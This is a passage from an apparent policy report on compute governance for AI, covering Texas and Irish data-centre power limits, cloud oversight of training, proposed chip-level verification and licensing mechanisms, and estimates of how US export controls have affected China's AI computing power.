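That threshold makes sense for protecting farmland but would be too high for a strict ceiling on AI. A 60-megawatt site, which the restriction doesn't cover, could hold about 41,000 H100s:

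- 60,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 41,400 H100s
- 41,400 × 3.08 × 10^21 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days

It could pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks.

### The Texas pause

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that by August 2026 large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and that about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. State regulators had just approved a new way to share out the grid's capacity. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) reported that ERCOT would study applicants of 75 megawatts or more together, with a final transmission plan for the first group due in autumn 2027.

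On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit data centres before letting any more connect. He cited affordable energy, a reliable grid and water. The same day, ERCOT suspended its study and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. The order exempted three groups:

- data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026);
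- data centres that generate their own power and don't need the grid;
- data centres in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, which include about 50 counties by the count in The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

A second order, on 21 September, required the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still being issued. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system so that staff could review each application on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

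The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. ERCOT plans to finish its audit by 10 December, and the commission will discuss it on 17 December. Even after that, the pause may continue because Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November's election and takes office in January, has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws.

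#### What the queue contained

The 474 gigawatts were never a good forecast. In September ERCOT kept 362 projects totalling about 194 gigawatts in its first group and excluded 373 others requesting 302 gigawatts. Even 194 gigawatts is twice the state's record demand. The head of the commission said in June that much of the load would never come to Texas.

Applying is cheap compared with building. Most applicants had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes. For a block the size of Abilene's November expansion, that would be:

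- 206 × $50,000 = $10.3 million, against a capital cost of $7.8 billion

A government that rationed connections by simply cutting the queue in half might remove only projects that nobody was going to build.

The audit has been more useful for gathering information. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects about their ownership, energy, water and public subsidies, and 95 per cent answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The companies had a strong reason to reply because they were waiting for power. By 3 December, only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. A regulator could use the same leverage to ask how many chips each site would hold, although the topics reported so far don't include chips.

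### Moving away and making power

Four months is too short to show whether Texas drove projects elsewhere, but developers can look to the exemptions for ways around the pause. Mondaq's lawyers advised clients who were in a hurry to consider starting up without going through ERCOT's connection process. Abilene gained its 206 megawatts while the pause was in force. Some of OpenAI's other Stargate sites will generate their own power from gas, as planned before the Texas order.

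In Ireland, a data centre that leaves the electricity grid and generates its own power from gas may still depend on the gas network, which the same regulator controls. An analysis by the regulator found that 17 planned data centres would use as much gas as six large power stations, The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports. They would get cheaper gas in return for accepting possible cuts to their supply. A proposal described in Mondaq's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) would let the gas network interrupt supply to large new customers, including data centres with on-site gas generators.

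Local limits mostly change where data centres go, because a company that can't build in Singapore can build in Johor. To reduce total capacity, the main host countries would have to act together and cover sites that generate their own power. Without such an agreement, a government that restricts its own data centres gives up some influence over the chips that end up abroad.

### Rationing by customer

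Limits on electricity treat everyone in a building alike. A cloud provider can be more selective because it knows which customer has which chips. To send a bill, it records how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 30 days:

- at 40 per cent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers: about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- at full peak speed with 8-bit numbers: about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

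The customer's bill alone rules out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but not one of 10^25. It doesn't show whether the customer trained a model.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers can often tell large-scale training from inference without reading a customer's code or data, because the two use chips and networks in different ways and providers can already see much of this use. They propose requiring providers to secure their systems, keep records for regulators, verify what large customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Identity checks on customers would support the records by showing when one company controls several accounts.

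The method leaves a large gap in oversight where the developer owns the chips. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so a regulator would have to rely on the companies' own reports. Operators that only lease out space and power couldn't help the regulator much either.

#### The proposed US identity checks

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for the training reports. The proposed identity checks rested on an order from Trump's first term, which stayed in force.

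The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't fill this gap, because its control on use applies to data centres outside the United States (Milbank, *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers, whose data centres in the United States hold much of the world's AI compute.

#### Chinese customers abroad

Reporters have documented in some detail how Chinese companies rent chips abroad. In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described how four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. If each server held eight H100s, that was about 2,400 chips, or 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit that the US set in November 2026. Because the engineers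 carried the data by hand, the transfer would not have shown up in network traffic between the two countries.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres. The report does not show how common the practice is. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide two-fifths of China's AI computing power, which would make the practice very common, but this is a single estimate. US rules generally allowed these rentals at the time, so the companies had less reason to hide them than they do now.

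#### Renting instead of owning

Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres that inspectors could find, and small users could still use them. The change would be modest, since a few large companies already own most of the world's AI compute. But it would make small businesses and universities more dependent on those companies, and some small users have good reasons to keep sensitive data on their own machines.

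Renting also makes it easier for a small customer to become a large one. A laboratory that owns 16 H100s would need years to train a model using 10^24 FLOP, but it could do so in a month by renting 1,000 from a cloud company. Barnett's proposal therefore makes chips easier to locate but leaves cloud companies with more customers to check.

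## Whether chips in use can be metered, slowed or switched off

A cloud company's bill doesn't show whether a customer trained a model on the rented chips. To find that out, a regulator needs evidence from the chips or from the building they run in. To limit training, the regulator also needs some control over the chips after they are sold. Researchers have designed many tools for both purposes but built few of them.

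### What exists and what is only a design

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 such methods by how close they were to use. He based each rating on the most advanced version that anyone had publicly documented, and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. The ratings come from published papers, not from tests of his own. The table shows those that bear on chips in use:

| Readiness | Checking what chips do | Limiting what chips do |
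|---|---|---|
| Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power meters, inspections, software that recognises training if the customer doesn't disguise it | Suspending a cloud customer's account |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Software that recognises disguised training, signed reports from chips' existing security features | Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chips |
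| Plausible, but no working prototype | Training fingerprints, tamper-resistant counters, flexible guarantees | Operating licences, off-switches, remote disablement |
| Concept only | | Link caps built into chips, joint approval of training runs |

The software in the top row identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 customers are training large models and the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction:

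- customers correctly flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- customers wrongly flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

About five in six flagged customers would be doing something else. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are trying to evade detection.

The H100 already has counters, which Nvidia built for debugging, that record its operations, memory use and data traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter chips but the easiest to cheat. They would suit a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies better than a treaty between rivals.

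The H100 can also run work in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read, and produce a signed report on the software it is running. In principle, a developer could use this to prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. But the version Ansari describes doesn't support work spread over many chips, as frontier training always is. Nvidia has suggested that its next generation of chips will.

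### Fingerprints of a training run

The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips keep a record of the models they train. In outline, the scheme has five steps:

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware, its built-in software, takes a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a fingerprint. This is a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed.
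2. The chip stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer declares the training run and keeps its own snapshots, with a note of which data the model saw between them.
4. Inspectors choose some chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the declared run.
5. The inspectors repeat short stretches of the training. If the declaration is true, the data and code should turn one snapshot into the next, apart from small rounding differences.

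The fingerprints don't reveal the weights, which stay with the developer. Inspectors also don't need to examine many chips. Suppose an owner secretly uses 3,250 of the 100,000 H100s at a site, enough to train a 10^25 FLOP model in 90 days. Each chip picked at random has a 3.25 per cent chance of having taken part:

- after 91 picks: 1 − 0.9675^91 ≈ 95 per cent

This only works if the owner can't erase the fingerprints or remove the guilty chips before the visit.

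Repeating part of the training uses up computing time. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 3.42 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so checking 1 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run would take:

- 10^23 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) ≈ 2,900 chip-days, or 1,000 H100s for about three days

This would require the inspectors to see real weights and data, which a company would be reluctant to hand over. Mathematical proofs could confirm the result without revealing either, but Shavit found them too inefficient for models of this size. He suggested instead that both sides agree on a neutral cluster for the checks. Everyone would then have to trust that cluster and the firmware that makes the fingerprints. Ansari adds that nobody has yet produced a checking procedure that is both efficient and provably secure, a problem Shavit left for future work.

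### Measurements outside the chip

Tampering with the firmware would make the fingerprints worthless. In 2025, Baker and several colleagues proposed a layered system that doesn't depend on any single check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it adds power and network measurements taken outside the chips, re-runs of declared work, on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and protection for whistleblowers.

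Suppose an operator claims that a group of chips is answering users' questions, but is secretly training a model on them. A power meter might not reveal this, since both jobs can keep the chips busy, but a network meter might, because chips that train a model together regularly exchange large updates. If the operator disguised that traffic too, inspectors could take a sample of the answers the chips supposedly produced, run the same questions through the declared model and compare the results. To pass this check, the operator would have to do the declared work somewhere, which would take chips away from the secret training.

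The meters would sit on the cables and power lines, and inspectors would look more closely if the readings didn't match the operator's declaration. An honest operator would have to pay for the equipment, admit inspectors and set aside some computing time for re-runs. Both sides would also have to trust the meters. The host country would worry that the meters were copying secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the host had altered them.

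Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no licences or kill switches in this system. The system could expose a forbidden training run, but governments would need other means to stop one.

### Licences that run out

A chip with an operating licence would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed the licence. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed a version that runs in firmware. In another of his designs, described by Ansari, thousands of circuits spread across the chip each control an essential part of it. Each circuit generates a random number, and the authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to an allowance, which falls as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks its part of the chip.

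The circuits would take up little room. With 10,000 of them on an H100, at about 40,000 transistors each:

- 10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion ≈ 0.5 per cent of the chip

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against attacks.

How long a licence lasts depends on what the allowance counts. If it counted operations and allowed 10^21 per chip, an H100 could run for:

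- about 29 days at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed
- about 6 days at its full peak 8-bit speed

The main advantage of expiring licences over location checks is that officials don't have to find a smuggled chip to stop it. The chip stops working when its licence expires, wherever it is, whereas a chip that fails to respond to a location check has to be investigated. Licences don't show what a chip is computing, however, so the authority would still need other evidence to decide whether to issue a customer's next licence.

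Legitimate users would depend on the authority to renew their licences on time. The chips added at Abilene in November cost $7.8 billion. If their owner spreads that cost over five years, each day they sat idle because of a late licence would waste about $4.3 million. Longer licences would reduce this risk, but would also give a smuggler more time to use the chips.

RAND, an American research organisation, has described a milder version in which a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features under licence, is a commercial precedent. Even at that level, 10,000 H100s would perform like 100 normal ones and could train a 10^24 FLOP model, the size at which MIRI's treaty starts to ban training, in about ten months.

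### Caps on links between chips

Large training runs normally need thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. A link cap would let a chip communicate quickly with a fixed group of approved chips and only slowly with any others. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, compared with the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second in its 2022 export rule.

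The chip would store the list of its approved partners, and the cap would always apply, so nobody would have to detect a violation or send a signal. Governments would have to trust the manufacturer to set up the groups properly. The cap would burden anyone with a legitimate need to link many chips, such as scientists running large simulations. Ansari found no analysis showing which speed would stop frontier training without affecting these users.

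Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some limit on links, but developers are learning to train with less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. For one of these models, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. Suppose that a group of chips had to send a full copy of a 10-billion-weight model each time, at two bytes per weight, over a single capped link:

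- 10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes
- 20 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per second = 20 seconds, or less than 1 per cent of 38 minutes

The calculation is rough because several groups would have to combine their results, but it suggests the proposed cap would hardly slow such a run. A model with a trillion weights would need 33 minutes for each exchange over the same link, so the cap would slow its training much more unless the developer divided the transfer among many chips. Researchers still don't know whether training with so little communication can produce models that match the frontier.

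### Flexible guarantees

Most of the devices described so far would enforce one fixed rule. In 2025, Petrie and several colleagues proposed a more adaptable device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. It would put the guard processor mentioned earlier, which monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Governments could change the rules it enforces without replacing the chip.

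The guard processor could count a chip's operations, record fingerprints of the training data and check whether the chip still had a valid licence. It could also help an owner prove that they had not carried out a large secret run. If a cluster had performed 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month and the owner could account for 4.9 × 10^24, a secret run could have used at most 10^23 FLOP, which is too little to fall under MIRI's ban.

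The guard would hold its own secret keys. If it detected an intrusion, it would erase them and might permanently disable the chip, so an owner could lose an expensive chip to a false alarm. The guard might also slow the chip, since all data would pass through it. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

Users would have to trust the companies that designed and built the guard. Petrie and his colleagues recommend basing it on published designs that anyone can examine, though buyers would still need some assurance that the factory had followed them. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect high physical security to take several years. They think the most ambitious version, in which chips would check compliance entirely by themselves, is unlikely to be accepted, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

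### Remote shutdown and cutting the power

An authority that licenses chips can disable one remotely by refusing to renew its licence. It could do so if the owner broke a rule or, under a proposal for "region locking", if it couldn't verify that the chip was in an approved country. This could seriously harm honest owners, because a network fault might look like a violation. Ansari thinks the technology needs more research but sees the politics as the main obstacle, since most countries import their chips and would be giving a foreign authority power over them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no comparable power to switch off a member's reactor.

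Slowing a chip would be less drastic than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a simulation of an older Nvidia chip in which limiting parts of the memory system cut performance by up to 80 per cent. Nobody has built such limits into a real chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a fallback, cutting the electricity to a site under inspection. This requires no new chips and can be done from a single point. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. If the site had its own generators, disconnecting it from the grid would not be enough, and inspectors would need access to the switches inside.

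Everyone would need to trust the people with access to those switches, because a power cut would stop hospital record systems and weather forecasts along with the suspect training run. Ma and Forzani raise the same objection to switching off a whole chip, since other work may be running on it. A regulator could limit the damage by requiring large training runs to use separate buildings or power lines.

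### Physical tampering

A chip's owner physically holds it and can try to defeat its controls. The security features on today's chips mainly protect cloud customers from each other and don't protect the chip from physical attack.

Ansari replies that how strong the controls must be depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid a fee will probably look for software flaws, which manufacturers already know how to reduce. A well-funded criminal group might attack some chips physically, so breaking the controls has to cost more than complying with them. A government with specialised laboratories could probably break any given chip, but would struggle to break thousands. Such a government would be more dangerous if it could corrupt the design or the factory, because every chip produced would then have the same weakness.

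Ansari therefore wants tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as a broken seal does at a nuclear plant. That could work under a treaty whose members admit inspectors. It is less useful for export controls, because buyers of smuggled chips will not let inspectors examine them.

### Chips already sold

Most of these devices would appear only in new chips, and the world already has tens of millions of H100-equivalents without them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that meters or limits use, and that the hardware would take another four years to become widespread. If they began in January 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

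Old chips matter less each year because new ones are faster and companies keep buying more of them. Some old chips may also be able to run new firmware, if their owners agree to install it. For the rest, meters outside the chip could help because they don't depend on the chip's internal security. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such meters could cover every case. The meters can't help with chips that inspectors haven't found.

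Governments can require these features today only because so few factories make advanced chips. If China or another country builds a competitive industry during the delay, its buyers could choose chips without them. Ansari therefore recommends starting the research early, though he can't say how long governments will be able to require the features.

### Abuse of the key

Whoever controls the licensing key could use it for purposes unrelated to AI safety, such as winning a trade dispute. Nvidia's security chief argued in August 2025 that putting back doors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Foreign buyers are also suspicious, as China showed when it questioned Nvidia about location features.

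With licences that expire, someone who stole the key used to issue them could keep forbidden chips running but would not automatically be able to stop other people's. To do that, an attacker would have to block renewals until the allowances ran out, and a long allowance would give owners time to respond. A command that stopped chips immediately would be much more dangerous if an attacker gained control of it.

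Petrie and his colleagues would spread the power by requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. If approval had to be unanimous, one member could hold up everyone's licences, while under majority rule the others could shut off a rival's chips. Neither rule would reassure China if most of the group were American allies. No prototype of a joint signing system exists, and there is no agreed procedure for when a member doesn't respond. A system used only to approve very large training runs would at least not affect ordinary computing.

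### Foster's plan for operating licences

American lawmakers have so far avoided kill switches. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that a draft of the Chip Security Act, the bill on locating exported chips, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft deferred throttling until after a feasibility study.

Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The bill would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

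The plan's effect depends on details that a bill would have to settle. If a chip checked its licence only once, when it connected, it would keep working after a later violation. Regular renewal would give officials continuing control, but would make every owner depend on them. The bill would also have to specify who issued the licences and whether it covered chips used inside the United States. If it did, the licences could help enforce a ceiling on American companies, which export controls can't do.

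The private assurance that Foster says Nvidia gave him was about finding chips. A licence system could build on the signed reports that chips like the H100 already produce, and might work fairly soon for owners who cooperate. But Ansari finds that more research is needed to build one that could withstand a determined government with physical access to the chips.

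## Whether limiting computing power limits what AI can do

Export controls, ceilings on training and operating licences for chips all assume that a developer with less computing power will build weaker AI. No country has imposed a ceiling yet, so most of the evidence comes from the American export controls on China. These could have weakened Chinese AI only if they reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, and if the developers built worse models as a result. The evidence is much better for the supply of chips than for the models.

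### China's computing power by route

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates what Chinese companies had obtained by about the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Route | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
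| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because it draws on companies' published accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher central estimate for smuggling, 660,000. The figure for rented chips comes from a simulation that relies on many guesses, including how many rentals are undiscovered.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the chips in a training run need fast links to each other, not to the developer's office, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in South-East Asia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's figures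 imply something similar:

- 1,026,000 ÷ (460,000 + 452,000 + 904,000) ≈ 56 per cent

Without the rented chips, China's total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 per cent of the 20 million that the leading designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States.

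ChinaTalk also worked backwards from the computing that China's models need for training and for answering users. That gave a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, including a training cluster of about 128,000. To get from there to the whole stock, it assumed that only 20 per cent of the capacity was in use:

- 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million

The close match with the first total depends on that assumption. At 40 per cent, the answer would have been 1.4 million.

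### The licensed chips that waited in Hong Kong

The US government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese buyers in 2026, but few arrived. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. In August the Chinese government approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

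Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) puts that revenue at $107.6 billion. On 17 November Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned that month, said the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

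About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The number in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion, which equals only about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each, the price of an H100. That figure also covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the waiting chips as sold.

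American officials had already agreed to allow the export of these chips. China went without them because its own government wanted to depend less on American technology. The number of chips involved could have been much larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that with three million H200s in 2026, China would gain an amount of computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029.

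### Huawei's chips and their memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's output is at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's. If American buyers took 72 per cent of Nvidia's output, matching their share of all AI compute since 2022, they would get about 16.6 million H100-equivalents. They also buy other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

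SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei can partly make up for this by putting more silicon into each package, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and each failed package wastes more silicon.

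SMIC probably has enough capacity for the logic dies, though. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers (discs of silicon) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If it used them all for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei needs about 3 million for its 1.5 million chips, since each contains two.

Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI divides Huawei's expected production for 2026 by the kind of memory each chip uses:

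- 750,000 chips with slower, more ordinary memory that Chinese factories can make
- 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory, from a stockpile or from smugglers
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 of the same model with smuggled high-bandwidth memory

Only 16 per cent of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

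The effect of the controls is clearer in Huawei's chip designs than in its output. The company split its Ascend 950 into two versions, and the one with ordinary memory, the 950PR, has only half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's best chip of 2025. The worldwide memory shortage may be part of the reason, since even Nvidia plans to reduce the memory specifications of its flagship chip next year.

Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Nvidia's larger supply of usable memory and the greater computing power its chips have per gigabyte.

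- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's output
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times Huawei's output

In this forecast, China's memory makers expand quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. The forecast leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026, so Huawei's real output could be higher. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

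Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts for computing:

- Horinger: 170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent
- Colossus 2: 1,246,000 kW ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent

China can probably bear that cost, because its electricity supply is growing fast.

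### What China would have had without the rules

None of these figures shows how much the American rules reduced China's computing power. Measuring that would require comparing China with a similar country that faced no export controls, and no such country exists. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't work either, because the AI boom that began soon afterwards would have changed its purchases even without the rules.

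Comparing China with the United States is no better, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without controls. Beijing's limits on imports reduced their purchases further.

A rough estimate is possible for the 2023 rule, which led Nvidia to design the H20. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on that chip. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s, equal to 224,000 H100s in arithmetic. Had the buyers spent the same money on H100s:

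- $18 billion ÷ $31,000 ≈ 580,000 H100s

By this measure, the rule cut the computing power they could buy by about 60 per cent. The loss was smaller for running models, which the H20 arguably does better than the H100. Nvidia might also not have had that many H100s to spare.

Buyers who lose one source of chips look for another. When the United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, smugglers replaced some of the lost supply, and Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Tang and Tran think limits on renting computing power could push Chinese companies towards buying chips or smuggling them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could therefore reduce China's rented computing power by more than it reduces the country's total.

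The controls have probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, especially for training, but nobody can say how much less.

### Models built under a shortage

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has blamed the American bans, and by January 2026 other leaders of the Chinese industry were tempering expectations about the race with the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). These statements are weak evidence, because a company that has fallen behind has an incentive to blame a lack of chips rather than its own engineers.

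Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

Others may have had more success. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Suppose these were Huawei 910Cs, each worth about 0.77 H100s, and that they ran as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier examples:

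- 50,000 × 0.77 × 3.08 × 10^21 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days

By this calculation, the chips could have completed a large training run even at a much smaller share of their peak speed. The calculation doesn't show that the run took place or that the model was good.

A national shortage of chips also doesn't necessarily stop a single company from training a good model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 90 days, and China has access to thousands of times as many. Controls are more likely to affect how many large training runs Chinese developers can do, how many experiments they try first and how many users they can serve. Outsiders know little about these things because developers rarely disclose what hardware they use.

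DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. Critics of chip controls can argue that a company short of chips nearly caught up, while supporters can reply that it would have caught up sooner with more chips. R1 doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with an unlimited supply.

Scarcity could help Chinese developers in the long run, because it gives them a strong reason to get more out of each chip. Huawei can also find faults in its software whenever they train a model on its Ascend chips. Epoch AI considers this a plausible way for Huawei to catch up, but finds that the process has barely begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead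 of the West on compute*.

### How fast better methods reduce the need for chips

The faster algorithmic efficiency improves, the faster a limit on compute weakens, because developers need less compute to reach a given capability. They can improve efficiency with a better network design, cleaner data or a better way of adjusting the weights.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Such estimates depend on which capability a researcher tracks and which improvements count. Someone who includes distillation, for example, may find much faster progress than someone who doesn't. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is:

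- years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly factor)

For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, this gives:

| Yearly factor | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 | 1 year | 10^23 FLOP |
| 60 | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s. After three years of progress at the slowest rate, about 1,200 could train an equally capable model in the same time. At the fastest rate, a single H100 could train it in two weeks. Progress seems unlikely to continue at that pace for three years, so the factor of 60 a year more likely describes a short burst or one kind of task. But even a factor of 10 a year would cause problems for a ceiling on computing power, because after three years about 33 H100s could train the model in 90 days.

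To keep limits on computing power effective, the MIRI treaty would restrict research on better methods and lower the limits when necessary. Barnett warns that training spread over many small sites could also weaken thresholds for registering chips.

### Who gains from better methods

Export controls are meant to keep China behind, and more efficient methods don't necessarily narrow the gap. If every developer needs only a third as much compute for the same result, a developer with seven times as many chips can still do seven times as much. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that methods that let Huawei's chips work with slower memory would also ease Nvidia's memory shortage.

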